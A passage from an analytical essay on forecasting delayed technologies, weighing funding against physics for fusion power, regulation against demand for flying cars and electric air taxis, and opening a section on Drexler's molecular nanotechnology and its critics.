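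### Why the money stopped

Congress cut fusion along with other energy research in the same years, and it began the cuts while tokamaks were improving quickly. The main change was that energy no longer seemed urgent. The price of oil roughly halved in 1986, and it was hard to justify spending billions of dollars on a power source that would arrive after 2000 to relieve a shortage that had already ended.

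Laser fusion did much better over the same period because the nuclear weapons program paid for it, including the National Ignition Facility. The government was willing to pay for fusion when fusion had an immediate use.

Some of the funding shortage also came from technical doubts within the field, and better results might have brought in more money. As budgets shrank in the 1980s, managers protected tokamaks by taking money from other magnetic designs. Many scientists thought the tokamak was too complicated to make a good power plant, and in the early 1990s they rebelled, which slowed the US tokamak effort further.

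### Whether the plan would have worked

Underfunding explains why nobody tested the 1976 plan. It does not tell us whether the plan would have succeeded.

The planners had a fair idea of the machine they needed. They expected a reactor's plasma to carry a current of about 10 million amperes, and ITER's designers, with decades more data, settled on 15 million. But in 1976 electron temperatures in a typical tokamak were only 1 to 2 keV, and a reactor needed about 10 keV. Theory predicted that heat would escape in a significantly different way just above the temperatures that experiments had reached. The planners were counting on experiments on a new machine to show how it would escape.

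The 1976 timetable also called for work on the ignition machine to begin in 1979, three years before the discovery of H-mode, on which ITER's design depends. Engineers could easily have built a large machine that fell short of ignition, or a better-funded program might have run more experiments and found H-mode sooner. Nobody can tell from the historical record which would have happened.

TFTR offers a little evidence, since the government did pay for that step. It started up in December 1982, about a year and a half late, which is a modest delay for a machine of its kind, but it fell well short of breakeven. Even if the planners had received all the money they asked for, they would probably have had to revise their dates at this point.

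The United States also accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, measured in working time, so its cuts cannot fully explain the delay. Other governments would have to have underspent too. They built large tokamaks, JET in Europe and JT-60 in Japan, but chose to share the cost of the next step, a machine big enough for a self-heating plasma.

### ITER

ITER is the best available test of what happens when governments keep paying for fusion. TechSpot puts the original price at around $5 billion and the total by 2024 at over $22 billion, with managers asking for $5 billion more.

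ITER's schedule has also slipped. Accounts of the first target date differ. TechSpot gives 2020, while an October 2026 report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, gives the mid-2010s and a total delay of about 18 years. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the two most recent schedules.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
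|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The widely reported nine-year slip in first operation exaggerates the delay. Under the 2016 schedule, operators would have run a brief, low-energy test in an incomplete machine and then resumed assembly. They now plan to install more parts first and begin research with a nearly complete machine. The date for deuterium-tritium fuel, which slipped by four years, is a better measure. It was 19 years away in 2016 and 15 years away in 2024, so eight years of work brought it only four years closer.

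Managers blamed the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, quality faults and overoptimistic planning, but did not list a shortage of money. One of the faults was in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the superconducting magnets. Helium tests revealed a leak in it late in 2021. According to Sözcü, chlorine left from silver plating had combined with stresses from bending and welding to crack the cooling pipes. The cracks were at most 2.2 millimeters deep, but the managers decided to replace about 23 kilometers of pipe. In July 2023 engineers had to lift a roughly 1,100-tonne module back out of the machine, then spent around half a year taking it apart, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026).

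Assembly has since gone better. On November 25 and 26, 2026, engineers lowered the seventh of nine modules into place. Chip.pl reports that assembly is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, though the 2034 and 2039 dates have not changed. ITER will not generate electricity even if everything works, so a demonstration plant would have to come later.

ITER has not made any plasma yet, so none of these setbacks came from the plasma. They don't support the view that the physics was the obstacle, but they do count against the view that only money was missing. Money and politics account for most of the 19 years between 1985, when the partners began planning the design, and 2004, when they still hadn't chosen a site. First operation is planned for 2034, another 30 years later, and the recorded problems in the later part of that period are mainly in manufacturing, assembly and management.

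### Private money

Private investors have recently started paying for fusion on a large scale. In the 12 months to July 2026, 56 companies raised a record $4.48 billion, according to an industry survey in Energy Live News' *Fusion sector secures record $4.48bn in funding* (2026). This took the total since 2021 to $14.24 billion.

Governments are spending more too. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share of ITER, counts about €20.35 billion of public and private funding from 2022 to 2025 in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. That is a little over $1 billion a year in 1978 dollars. Logic III needed about $740 million in an average year and $1.04 billion in its most expensive year.

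The world is now putting money into fusion at about the rate that the 1976 committee wanted from the United States alone. The comparison makes current funding look better than it is, because the €20.35 billion includes commitments that nobody has spent yet, and dozens of companies and several governments are dividing it among competing designs. Even so, if money was the main obstacle, someone should have a demonstration plant running by the mid-2040s, since Logic III allowed about twenty years from start to finish.

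Fusion companies still say they are short of money. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* reports that, in an earlier edition of the survey, companies estimated they would need another $77 billion to bring all their first pilot plants online, eight times what investors had committed by then. That would pay for dozens of plants, and the survey's publishers expect many of the companies to merge or drop out. In the 2026 edition, companies again named funding as the main short-term problem. For the longer term, they named wall materials that can withstand neutrons, power efficiency and making enough tritium, all of which were unsolved when money was scarce. Even so, 71 percent of them expect a fusion plant to supply a grid by the 2030s, though this forecast is not neutral because the companies are trying to raise money.

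Helion Energy has given one of the few fusion dates with a penalty attached. In 2023 it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts from 2028, and it may have to pay if it is late, according to Világgazdaság's *Nem elég az atom, már a Nap energiája is kell* (2026). Helion has since postponed full power to the end of 2030.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has raised nearly $3 billion. It originally planned to start SPARC, its compact tokamak, in 2025. In July 2026 it was aiming for scientific breakeven by 2027. No private company had reached scientific breakeven by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*.

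Both companies' schedules have slipped by about two years, whereas earlier fusion forecasts were off by decades. This is roughly what the money view predicts. But SPARC and Helion's first power plant are unfinished, and ITER, too, was once only a few years behind schedule.

### Forecasting the funders

A schedule that depends on a budget is useful to the people who decide the budget. In 1980 a member of Congress could reasonably ask what $15 billion would buy and by when. Forecasting when fusion power would arrive also required estimating how likely the government was to spend the money. Logic III needed funding in 21 consecutive annual budgets, from eleven Congresses and four presidents, and would not deliver electricity to a grid until the end.

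The 1976 committee stated its condition clearly, but people tend to leave out conditions when they repeat a date. Dean included his in 2004, when he wrote that a demonstration plant could still be running far sooner than the fifty years some people expected, given a timely commitment to engineering. He added that this was "admittedly not a likely scenario", so readers could accept all his views on the technology and still expect no plant.

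Funders also respond to events outside fusion research. To predict fusion funding, a forecaster in 1980 needed to foresee cheap oil. A forecaster in 2000, when the US program had a flat budget and no target date, needed to foresee that technology companies would run short of electricity and sign contracts for fusion power. Világgazdaság attributes much of the past year's surge in investment to these companies' growing demand for power.

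## Flying cars: blocked by rules, or unsuited to their use

Nobody has built a fusion power station, but people have been building and flying roadable aircraft since the 1930s. Both sides in the argument about flying cars accept this but disagree about why the machines never spread. One side blames lawsuits, regulators and a public that turned against powerful machines. The other thinks a flying car is a poor way to make most journeys, so few people would have bought one whatever the rules.

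### Machines that flew

The most promising early design was the autogiro, which looks like a helicopter with a propeller on its nose. The engine drives only the propeller. As the machine moves forward, air flowing up through the rotor spins the blades, which provide lift as a wing would. An autogiro can't hover, but it needs only a short field to take off and land, and if the engine fails it settles to the ground under its spinning rotor. In October 1936 a test pilot working for Harold Pitcairn, the leading American builder, landed one in a park in downtown Washington. Later that month he folded back the blades and drove it to the Commerce Department.

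Molt Taylor's Aerocar was a small car that could tow its own wings and tail as a trailer. At an airfield, the driver attached them and took off. It first flew in 1949, and the Civil Aeronautics Administration, then the aviation regulator, certified it as airworthy in 1956. Taylor built only six. By the usual account, a Texas manufacturer offered to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many.

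The engineer J. Storrs Hall tells the inventors' stories differently in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the fullest statement of the view that rules were to blame. An anonymous reader's review on Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review*, summarizes several of these stories. The US government took over Pitcairn's rotor patents during the Second World War and broke its promise to return them. He fought the case for the rest of his life, and it was decided in his favor 17 years after his death. Robert Fulton had a successful flying car, but his backers tired of paying to meet government production standards. Taylor was still negotiating with Ford in 1975 when, he said, federal agencies blocked the deal "because everybody would have one" and the agencies could not handle the traffic.

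Fulton's story supports Hall most directly. Pitcairn's dispute was about patents, so it would have hurt him under any safety rules. Taylor was explaining the loss of his own deal, and it is odd that officials would fear everybody buying a machine for which he had struggled to find 500 customers.

### Hall's case

Hall learned to fly and bought a plane while researching the book. "The reason we don't have flying cars today isn't technological feasibility," he writes in a passage that Thierer quotes in *How To Get the Future We Were Promised*.

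Hall thinks people underestimate the uses of a flying car. *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a favorable review from The Roots of Progress, describes his comparison of airlines with railroads. An airline passenger, like a train passenger a century ago, has to get to a terminal, leave on someone else's schedule and find another vehicle at the far end. A trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles therefore takes half a day, although the flight takes only 90 minutes. Hall also cites studies finding that people in every society travel for about an hour a day, whether on foot or by car. If a vehicle doubles how far they can go in that hour, they can reach four times the area. On this argument, the main benefit would be trips that people don't make today.

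Hall dates the decline to around 1970 and gives several connected causes. Courts began to hold manufacturers responsible for more accidents, and federal agencies wrote many more rules. He traces both to a cultural turn against using energy, which he calls "ergophobia" and blames largely on the environmental movement. The damage builds up over time because manufacturers make things cheaper and better by producing many of them and correcting mistakes, and a rule that forbids mistakes also stops this learning. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who agrees with Hall, quotes him as saying that anything installed in a certified airplane costs ten times what it otherwise would.

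Hall's statements make the date of 1970 less certain. In a passage Hanson quotes, Hall says people could have had flying cars in 1950 if not for the Depression and the Second World War. In another, copied in Sivers's reading notes, *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he says they would exist today if the regulatory environment of 1950 had lasted, but he puts the date at 1930 for aircraft. If the rules of 1930 were the last good ones, regulation was already a problem when Taylor first flew, and the changes of the 1970s could at most have made it worse.

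### The energy curve

Hall's broadest evidence is about energy. He finds that usable energy grew by about 7 percent a year for some three centuries, a trend he calls the Henry Adams curve after the historian who noticed it. Part of that growth came from a rising population. According to *J. Storrs Hall is impatient* (2023), a critical review, American energy use per person rose by 2 percent a year until the late 1970s and then stayed at about 10 kilowatts. That figure is an average over day and night and covers all uses, from heating to factories.

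Hall also graded the predictions of mid-century science fiction writers, and found that the more energy a technology needed, the further it fell short of what they predicted. Video phones and a global library arrived, but moon bases and thousand-mile-an-hour travel for a cent a mile did not.

Flying cars need a lot of energy. A four-seat light plane burns eight or nine gallons of fuel an hour. Flying one alone for an hour a day would use an average of about 12 kilowatts, more than an American now uses for all purposes. Hanson calculates that if the old trend had continued, each person would have about 30 times as much energy as now. He seems to have applied the 7 percent growth rate for total energy to each person, since fifty years of growth at 7 percent gives a factor of 30. At the per-person rate of 2 percent, the factor is 2.7. Hall's argument still holds, because even 27 kilowatts per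 person would leave room for the daily flight.

It is harder to show that the flat curve caused anything. If people stop buying machines that use more energy, energy use levels off, whatever their reason for not buying. Oil prices also jumped in 1973 and 1979, which gave people a reason to economize that had nothing to do with culture. A commenter on Hanson's post thought the curve had flattened before, at the end of the wood era and again between the world wars. The economist Noah Smith, in a review republished by Asia Times, points out that since 2000 American output per person has grown by 40 percent while energy use per person has fallen. The correlation with energy is evidence that something held back powerful machines in particular, but it doesn't show that the obstacle was political, because powerful machines are also expensive and dangerous.

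### The collapse of the light aircraft industry

The strongest evidence for Hall's view comes from the small-plane industry, which would probably have built flying cars. According to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, American manufacturers shipped 18,000 general aviation aircraft (those used for civil flying other than by airlines) in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston planes in the mid-1980s, and Piper entered bankruptcy in 1991. AIN (2024), an aviation trade publication, reports that most people in the industry named product liability as a chief cause of the collapse.

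Aircraft makers were unusually exposed to lawsuits because planes last so long. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, note that the big three manufacturers had been in business since around 1930 and could be sued by accident victims over any plane they had ever made. A study for the manufacturers' association, cited by GAO, found that the industry's annual spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. In 1987, Beech, Cessna and Piper each put the cost at $70,000 to $100,000 per new aircraft. In 1990, the average new single-engine piston plane sold for about $112,000.

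That cost per plane is partly a result of the collapse. A bill of $210 million comes to less than $12,000 each when divided among the 18,000 aircraft of 1978, but $84,000 each when divided among 2,500, AIN's figure for the mid-1980s. The bill depended mainly on planes already in the air, so as sales fell, fewer buyers shared it. Something else could have started the decline. GAO's experts mentioned recessions in 1980 and 1981–82, expensive fuel, and a glut of used planes from the boom years that could fly for another 30 years. Once sales had fallen, though, liability costs could easily have kept them down. Aircraft sales kept falling even though the economy grew for most of the 1980s, which favors Hall's explanation.

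Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, go further and attribute a 90 percent fall in sales to liability. They report that liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. This exactly matches the rise from $24 million to $210 million, so they probably used the same industry figures, and their study is not independent evidence of the cost. They also found that the lawsuits made flying more dangerous, because owners kept old planes longer, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent, and more people bought home-built planes, which crash more often.

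Those home-built planes are some of the best evidence that demand had survived. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes they had built themselves from kits than new ones from the traditional manufacturers.

But demand was small even at its peak. In 1978 Americans bought roughly 11 million new cars, or about 600 for every aircraft the industry shipped. Deliveries had also collapsed once before, long before the lawsuits. American factories delivered more than 30,000 light aircraft in 1946, when returning pilots were expected to make family flying common, but fewer than 4,000 in 1949. Hall's evidence explains why an industry that sold to enthusiasts shrank, but it doesn't show that the industry had been about to sell to the general public.

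### The 1994 reform

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 provided a test of part of Hall's explanation by barring lawsuits against manufacturers over planes and parts more than 18 years old. The bar immediately applied to about 65 percent of the fleet, according to Helland and Tabarrok. One major manufacturer told GAO that the number of lawsuits it was defending had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80.

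Production recovered only slightly. Cessna resumed making piston planes, and total shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, but this regained only 11 percent of the decline since 1978, and it came during a long economic boom that would have helped anyway. The average new piston aircraft cost 25 percent more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation, which manufacturers attributed partly to better equipment. In 2025, manufacturers worldwide delivered 3,230 airplanes, 1,782 of them with piston engines, according to AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025*.

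A defender of Hall can say that the law removed only one burden. Manufacturers were still liable for newer planes and still had to certify every design and part. The law may also have come too late, since the number of student pilots had fallen from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994, and an industry can't quickly replace a generation of customers. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because any disappointing reform can be called too small or too late.

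Evidence from the reform did support Hall on safety. Helland and Tabarrok compared planes just over and just under the 18-year limit and found that accidents became less likely once owners lost the right to sue. Owners flew less, especially at night, and filed more flight plans. So the lawsuits had made planes more expensive without making flying safer.

### Other countries, and cold fusion

If American rules were the obstacle, someone should have built flying cars where the rules were looser. *Where is my Flying Car*, a skeptical reader's notes, asks why other countries and start-ups didn't make more progress. Smith makes the same objection using the example of China, which Hall barely mentions. China has built the world's largest high-speed rail network and tolerates little environmental protest, but it is not rushing to give its citizens flying cars.

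The objection is weaker for aviation than for most industries. North America took 72.6 percent of the world's new piston airplanes in 2025 (Shay, 2026), so a manufacturer that can't sell in the United States has lost most of its market. Private flying has also never been easy in China, where the military controls most of the airspace. Still, Hall's theory has to explain the lack of flying cars in every rich country for half a century, including those with far fewer lawsuits than the United States.

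Hall's weakest material is on cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists reported that a tabletop experiment had produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and suggested that nuclei were fusing at close to room temperature. Hall argues that established scientists withheld funding from the idea to protect their own programs, which he calls the Machiavelli Effect. He gives a similar explanation for nanotechnology. Smith replies that public and private backers in several countries have since spent tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion, and none of the teams they funded could reliably reproduce the result. Hall allows that the reported heat may turn out to be an experimental error.

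This is a reason to be careful with Hall's judgment about causes, though it doesn't change the aircraft figures, which come from other people. He explains the failure of flying cars in much the same way as the failure of cold fusion, even though flying cars work and cold fusion probably doesn't. His explanation therefore can't help a forecaster tell a suppressed technology from a bad one.

### The power needed to hover

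The rival explanation is that the problem lies in the machine itself. *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a review of the book of the same title, suggests that the best answer is that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and "has catastrophic outcomes when done wrong". Of these three problems, energy use is the easiest to calculate.

A flying car that needs a runway is little better than a plane, because its owner has to drive to an airfield. To leave from a street or a roof, it has to take off vertically, which means holding itself up by throwing air downward. Suppose its rotors sweep an area A, and air of density ρ passes through them at speed v. The mass of air moved each second is ρAv. In the ideal case, the air speeds up to 2v below the rotor, so the thrust T, which is the mass per second times the speed gained, is 2ρAv². The power needed is the thrust times the speed of the air through the rotor,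 or Tv. Eliminating v gives:

P = T^1.5 / √(2ρA)

A vehicle of 2,000 kilograms weighs about as much as a large car. To hover, it needs thrust equal to its weight, or 19,620 newtons. At sea level, air has a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter. The table compares a rotor area that would fit over a car with one five times as large.

| | 10 square meters | 50 square meters |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter, if there is one rotor | 3.6 m | 8.0 m |
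| Ideal hover power | 555 kW | 248 kW |
| Power if the rotor is 70 percent efficient | 793 kW | 355 kW |
| Speed of the air below the rotor | 127 mph | 57 mph |

A car of the same weight needs about 17 kilowatts to hold 110 kilometers an hour (68 mph), assuming ordinary tires and a fairly streamlined body. Even in the ideal case, hovering takes about 15 times as much power with the large rotor and 33 times as much with the small one. To halve the hovering power, designers have to quadruple the rotor's area. A rotor that fits in a US traffic lane, which is about 3.6 meters wide, produces wind as strong as a major hurricane's and is likely to be loud.

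These numbers don't rule out flying cars. Hall writes of a "1000-horsepower flying car", and 793 kilowatts is 1,063 horsepower, so he knows what vertical takeoff requires. The vehicle needs this much power only briefly. Two minutes of ideal hovering with the large rotor uses about as much energy as half an hour of highway driving. When flying on wings, with lift about ten times its drag, the vehicle uses roughly three and a half times as much energy per mile as the car. Hall likes autogiros partly because they don't need power to hover.

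But the calculation weakens the claim that the problem was solved decades ago. The Aerocar needed an airfield, and the roadable autogiro needed a clear park. *J. Storrs Hall is impatient* points out that Hall's argument about the daily hour of travel calls for a vehicle that takes off vertically and then flies at 400 knots or more, which it describes as "rather hard to do". Nobody had built such a vehicle by 1950, let alone an affordable one. Hall is realistic about the price, and imagines nanotechnology cutting the cost of a flying car from $3 million to $10,000.

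### Pilots, weather and somewhere to go

Small planes are dangerous compared with most ways of traveling. GAO found that general aviation had about 7 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1998, down from about 10 in 1982 but still about 24 times the airlines' rate. At the 1998 rate, someone who flew Hall's hour a day could expect an accident about every 39 years. Few commuters would accept that risk, even though many of the accidents would be minor.

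Hall answers that insurers know the risk best, and that his own policy costs less than $800 a year and covers everything from hitting a bird to crashing into a house. The low premium is good evidence that a careful owner rarely damages other people's property. But the insurer set it for a trained pilot who could choose when to fly, and commuters would have less choice because they have to get to work.

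Pilot error causes more than two thirds of the accidents, so training matters. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying, a written test, a flight test and a medical certificate. Skills also fade, and GAO's experts said that many recreational pilots had given up because they feared they weren't flying enough to stay competent. A pilot needs a further qualification to fly in cloud, while a driver in bad weather can slow down or pull over.

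Companies that hire professional pilots are the part of general aviation that has done well, and their safety record is close to that of the airlines. Manufacturers delivered 854 business jets in 2025, according to AOPA. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2026) valued the year's aircraft deliveries at $35.7 billion, a record according to Shay. Aviation rules didn't stop rich customers from flying privately, though they may have priced out everyone else.

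Smith expects computers to do the flying eventually, but he doubts that people would buy flying cars even then. He argues that a car is cheaper and easier to park for short trips, and that airlines serve long ones. A flying car is clearly better only for trips of about 150 to 500 miles. Few people want to commute that far, and weekend trips of that length are too rare to justify buying an aircraft.

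Hall expects that people would build new towns and resorts at distances suited to flying cars, as they built suburbs for cars. Smith replies that nobody will build the resorts until people have the vehicles, or buy the vehicles until there are places to go. Cars overcame the same problem, but they were useful from the start for getting to the nearest town. Smith also thinks phones and video calls have replaced many trips to see other people. Young Americans traveled less than half as many miles a day in 2022 as two decades earlier, though the pandemic probably accounts for some of that drop. GAO's experts had noticed a similar shift among people who might once have learned to fly but took up boating, skiing or sports cars instead.

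### Electric air taxis as a test

Electric vertical-takeoff aircraft (eVTOLs) offer a new test of the two explanations. They spread their lift over several rotors, most of them cruise on wings, and investors have put billions of dollars into them. They are also late. Uber planned to start an air taxi service in 2023, according to the Russian site Pravda.ru's *Летающие такси оказались бессильны перед бюрократией*. Uber sold its air taxi division to the Californian company Joby Aviation, whose target launch date moved from 2024 to 2025 and then to 2026.

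Two German companies, Lilium and Volocopter, were the first to run out of money. Both filed for insolvency in late 2024, with neither aircraft certified. Volocopter had hoped to carry passengers during the Paris Olympics that summer. Lilium's aircraft used small fans in the wings, which suit fast cruising but make hovering use a great deal of power. Volocopter's had 18 rotors above the cabin and no wings, which made hovering easier but limited its range to about 20 miles. Slow certification made their money run out sooner, but both designs also had serious drawbacks, so the failures fit either view.

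In the United States, an aircraft needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers routinely. Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive* describes a five-stage process. The company and the FAA agree on safety standards for the new kind of aircraft, then on which tests will prove that it meets them. The company runs the tests and builds an aircraft to the final design, and FAA pilots fly it.

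Flying cars must meet a strict safety standard. New Atlas' *FAA greenlights eVTOL aircraft operations across the USA* puts the permitted chance of failure at around one in a billion hours of flight, which it calculates is about 1,500 times safer per mile than driving. Joby, founded in 2009, still has no certificate. Hilotin's *eVTOL aircraft, aka air taxis, face delays in the US* quotes an FAA training manager who said the gap "isn't technical capability anymore" and blamed the time it takes to coordinate approvals, pilot training and landing sites.

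In March 2026 the government loosened the rules by approving eight pilot programs in which companies could begin limited commercial flights before full certification. The transportation secretary expected the flights to start that summer. In July, Aviation Week's *Joby 'On Track' For Commercial Flights By Year-End* reported that Joby had only "a finite amount of work" left before its official test flights. In November, Joby and its rival Archer Aviation both postponed their first US passenger flights to 2027.

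AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) explains that the two companies are waiting for different things. Joby can't carry paying passengers under the program until FAA pilots begin the official tests. Those pilots are due to start training on the aircraft in the first half of 2027, and the tests usually take 6 to 18 months. Archer's aircraft has not yet switched from hovering to flying on its wings in a piloted flight, which Joby's did in April 2025. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Archer hopes to do this by the end of the year, but its current permit covers only takeoffs and landings on a runway.

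So Joby's delay is largely due to approval, and Archer's is partly due to engineering. Eve Air Mobility, a Brazilian company backed by the plane maker Embraer, also has engineering left to do. Its remotely piloted prototype has completed 91 percent of its planned test points but has not yet made a full transition to wing-borne flight, according to The Rio Times' *Eve's Air Taxi Clears 91% of Test Points* (2026). Eve's first aircraft that could be certified should fly in the second half of 2027.

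Friendlier governments have not made much difference so far. Dubai gave Joby a six-year exclusive right to run air taxis and hoped for flights in late 2025. In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *UAE flying taxis* (2026) reported that the country's regulators were still going through certification requirements with Joby and Archer in California. The UAE wanted the service and was free to write its own rules, so the delay there is some evidence against the view that American bureaucracy is the main obstacle.

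China is the best evidence for Hall's view that rules have held flying cars back. Its regulator certified EHang's pilotless two-seater in 2023, years before any American approval. New Atlas says EHang has flown commercial passengers since then, while Rodney Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no eVTOL was in commercial service. They may be counting different things, because EHang received its first permits for paid flights only in 2025, for short sightseeing trips. Smith calls it a niche service, allowed at only a few sites. China has shown that a willing regulator can certify an eVTOL much sooner, but so far this has led only to tourist rides.

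The aircraft now in testing won't settle whether people want flying cars of their own. Airforce Technology's *The rise of eVTOLs* gives their range as 32 to 80 kilometers (20 to 50 miles), far below the distances at which Smith thinks a flying car would beat the alternatives. It also predicts that only wealthy customers will use them at first. Eve's provisional orders average about $5 million per aircraft, and Joby's aircraft carries four passengers and a professional pilot. If these companies succeed, they will mostly compete with helicopters and airport taxis.

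### Rules depend on demand

Lawsuits and regulation explain much of the fall in light aircraft production, and probably a few years of Joby's delay. They explain much less about the decades before 1970, when Taylor had a certificate but could not find enough buyers. Eddie Rickenbacker's forecast that flying cars would be common by 1944 had failed about three decades before the lawsuits Hall cites.

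How strictly governments regulate a technology also depends on how much people want it. Hall argues that if the courts of 1900 had worked like today's, nobody would have got the family car, because Ford would have been sued every time someone steered a Model T into a ditch. He may be right, but cars killed a great many people in their early decades and governments still built roads for them, because millions of voters owned a car or wanted one. By contrast, the United States had only about 320,000 private pilots in 1984, and they and the manufacturers took nearly a decade to get a liability law through Congress. A technology that most people use every day has far more political protection, so a forecaster who expects rules to stop a technology also needs to ask how many people use it or want it.

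## Nanotechnology: never shown to be possible, or never tried

Inventors have built and flown flying cars, but for most of its history molecular nanotechnology has been supported only by calculations. This makes it the purest case of forecasting from theory. K. Eric Drexler and his supporters say it is late because governments funded different work under the same name. Critics say it is late because the calculations leave out the difficult chemistry, and some doubt that the full scheme can work at all.

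### From Feynman's lecture to a desktop factory

In his 1959 lecture, Richard Feynman imagined factories building smaller factories, until the smallest could handle atoms. Drexler turned the idea into a research proposal in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Chemists would design proteins as the first molecular machine parts, and engineers would use them to build better parts.

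His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) went much further. It described assemblers that could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", according to *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, is more careful, and he considers its analysis more certain. Its main design is a factory that could fit on a desk, in which conveyors bring material to the molecular arms and larger machines join the parts the arms make into something a person could hold.

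The key step is mechanosynthesis, making or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. In a flask, molecules collide at random, so a chemist has to choose ingredients that react in only one place. A mechanical arm could use much more reactive molecules, because they would touch nothing until the arm brought them to the right spot.

MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) described how this might work for diamond, whose surface normally has a protective layer of hydrogen. One tool, ending in a pair of carbon atoms with an unused bond, would pull off a hydrogen atom and leave a reactive spot. After it had made two spots side by side, another tool would set a pair of carbon atoms across them. Two more tools would insert single carbon atoms and put hydrogen back.

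According to *Nanosystems*, each arm in such machinery should be able to perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory should be able to build a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The arms could work this fast because they are so small. An arm a millionth as long as another can swing back and forth a million times as often with its tip moving at the same speed.

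A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to build it. Building it in three hours would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts the size of Drexler's arm at 4 million atoms. If those are mostly carbon, all the arms together would weigh less than half a gram. The numbers are therefore consistent, if someone can make the arms. Drexler proposes that factories would make both the arms and more factories, and that a set of these factories could double itself in under three hours.

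### The thermal noise calculation

An obvious worry is that heat keeps every molecule in constant motion, so a tiny arm would shake too much to place anything accurately. Drexler's reply rests on a short calculation. Treat the arm as a spring with stiffness k_s, measured in newtons of force per meter of displacement. A spring pushed a distance x from its resting point stores energy ½k_s x². At temperature T, heat gives it an average energy of ½k_B T in each direction, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If σ is the typical displacement, then:

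½k_s σ² = ½k_B T

σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

At room temperature, k_B T is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, which good scanning microscopes achieve, the tip's typical thermal displacement σ is 0.02 nanometers. That is about a seventh of the length of the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond, which is about 0.15 nanometers.

Large errors are rarer than small ones, but they still happen. The table counts an operation as a failure whenever the tip is off by more than half a bond length in one direction. This is fairly strict, since reactive spots on a real surface are usually more than a bond length apart.

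| Stiffness | Typical displacement at room temperature | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.20 nm | about 70 percent |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | about 1 in 4,400 |
| 30 N/m | 0.012 nm | about 1 in 6 billion |

Tripling the stiffness makes failures more than a million times rarer. Cooling the 10 N/m arm to 4 degrees above absolute zero also helps, reducing its wander to only 0.002 nanometers. Quantum uncertainty also blurs the tip's position, but far less than heat does at room temperature, according to the science encyclopedia AccessScience.

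This argument refutes the claim that thermal motion alone makes the scheme impossible. It also explains why advocates want to build with diamond, the stiffest material available. But the calculation starts with a stiff arm and doesn't show how to build one. Proteins and DNA, which chemists know how to design, are much softer than diamond. Drexler has sketched a first-generation machine made from such materials, and he told Open Philanthropy that it could work to a precision of about a nanometer but would not be stiff enough to position small molecules. Engineers would have to use soft machines to build stiff ones, or find some other way to make the first stiff arm.

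The calculation also doesn't show whether two molecules will react as intended once they are in position. MIT Technology Review estimated that an assembler would contain hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, all of which would have to be in the right place, so fewer than one operation in a billion could be allowed to fail. Chemists are pleased when 99 percent of their material turns into the right product. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, make about one mistake in 10,000. Cells make only about one mistake in a billion when they copy DNA, but only because they check and repair the copy.

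The theory also doesn't predict when nanotechnology will arrive. The 1997 article put the technology "a few decades away" and compared it with the computer. Inventors had the electrical relay and the idea of a programmed machine by the 1830s, but nobody built a relay computer until about a century later. According to the article, the delay came from the lack of a theory of computation, and nanotechnology would not have a similar problem. Even so, the example suggests that a sound idea isn't enough to predict when someone will build the technology.

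### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The most famous critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, around ten by Rintamaki's account, and that a machine would need a finger to control each of them. He said the fingers, which are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of an atom when they should. The Foresight Institute recounts that Smalley answered the title of Feynman's lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", by saying there was "not that much room".

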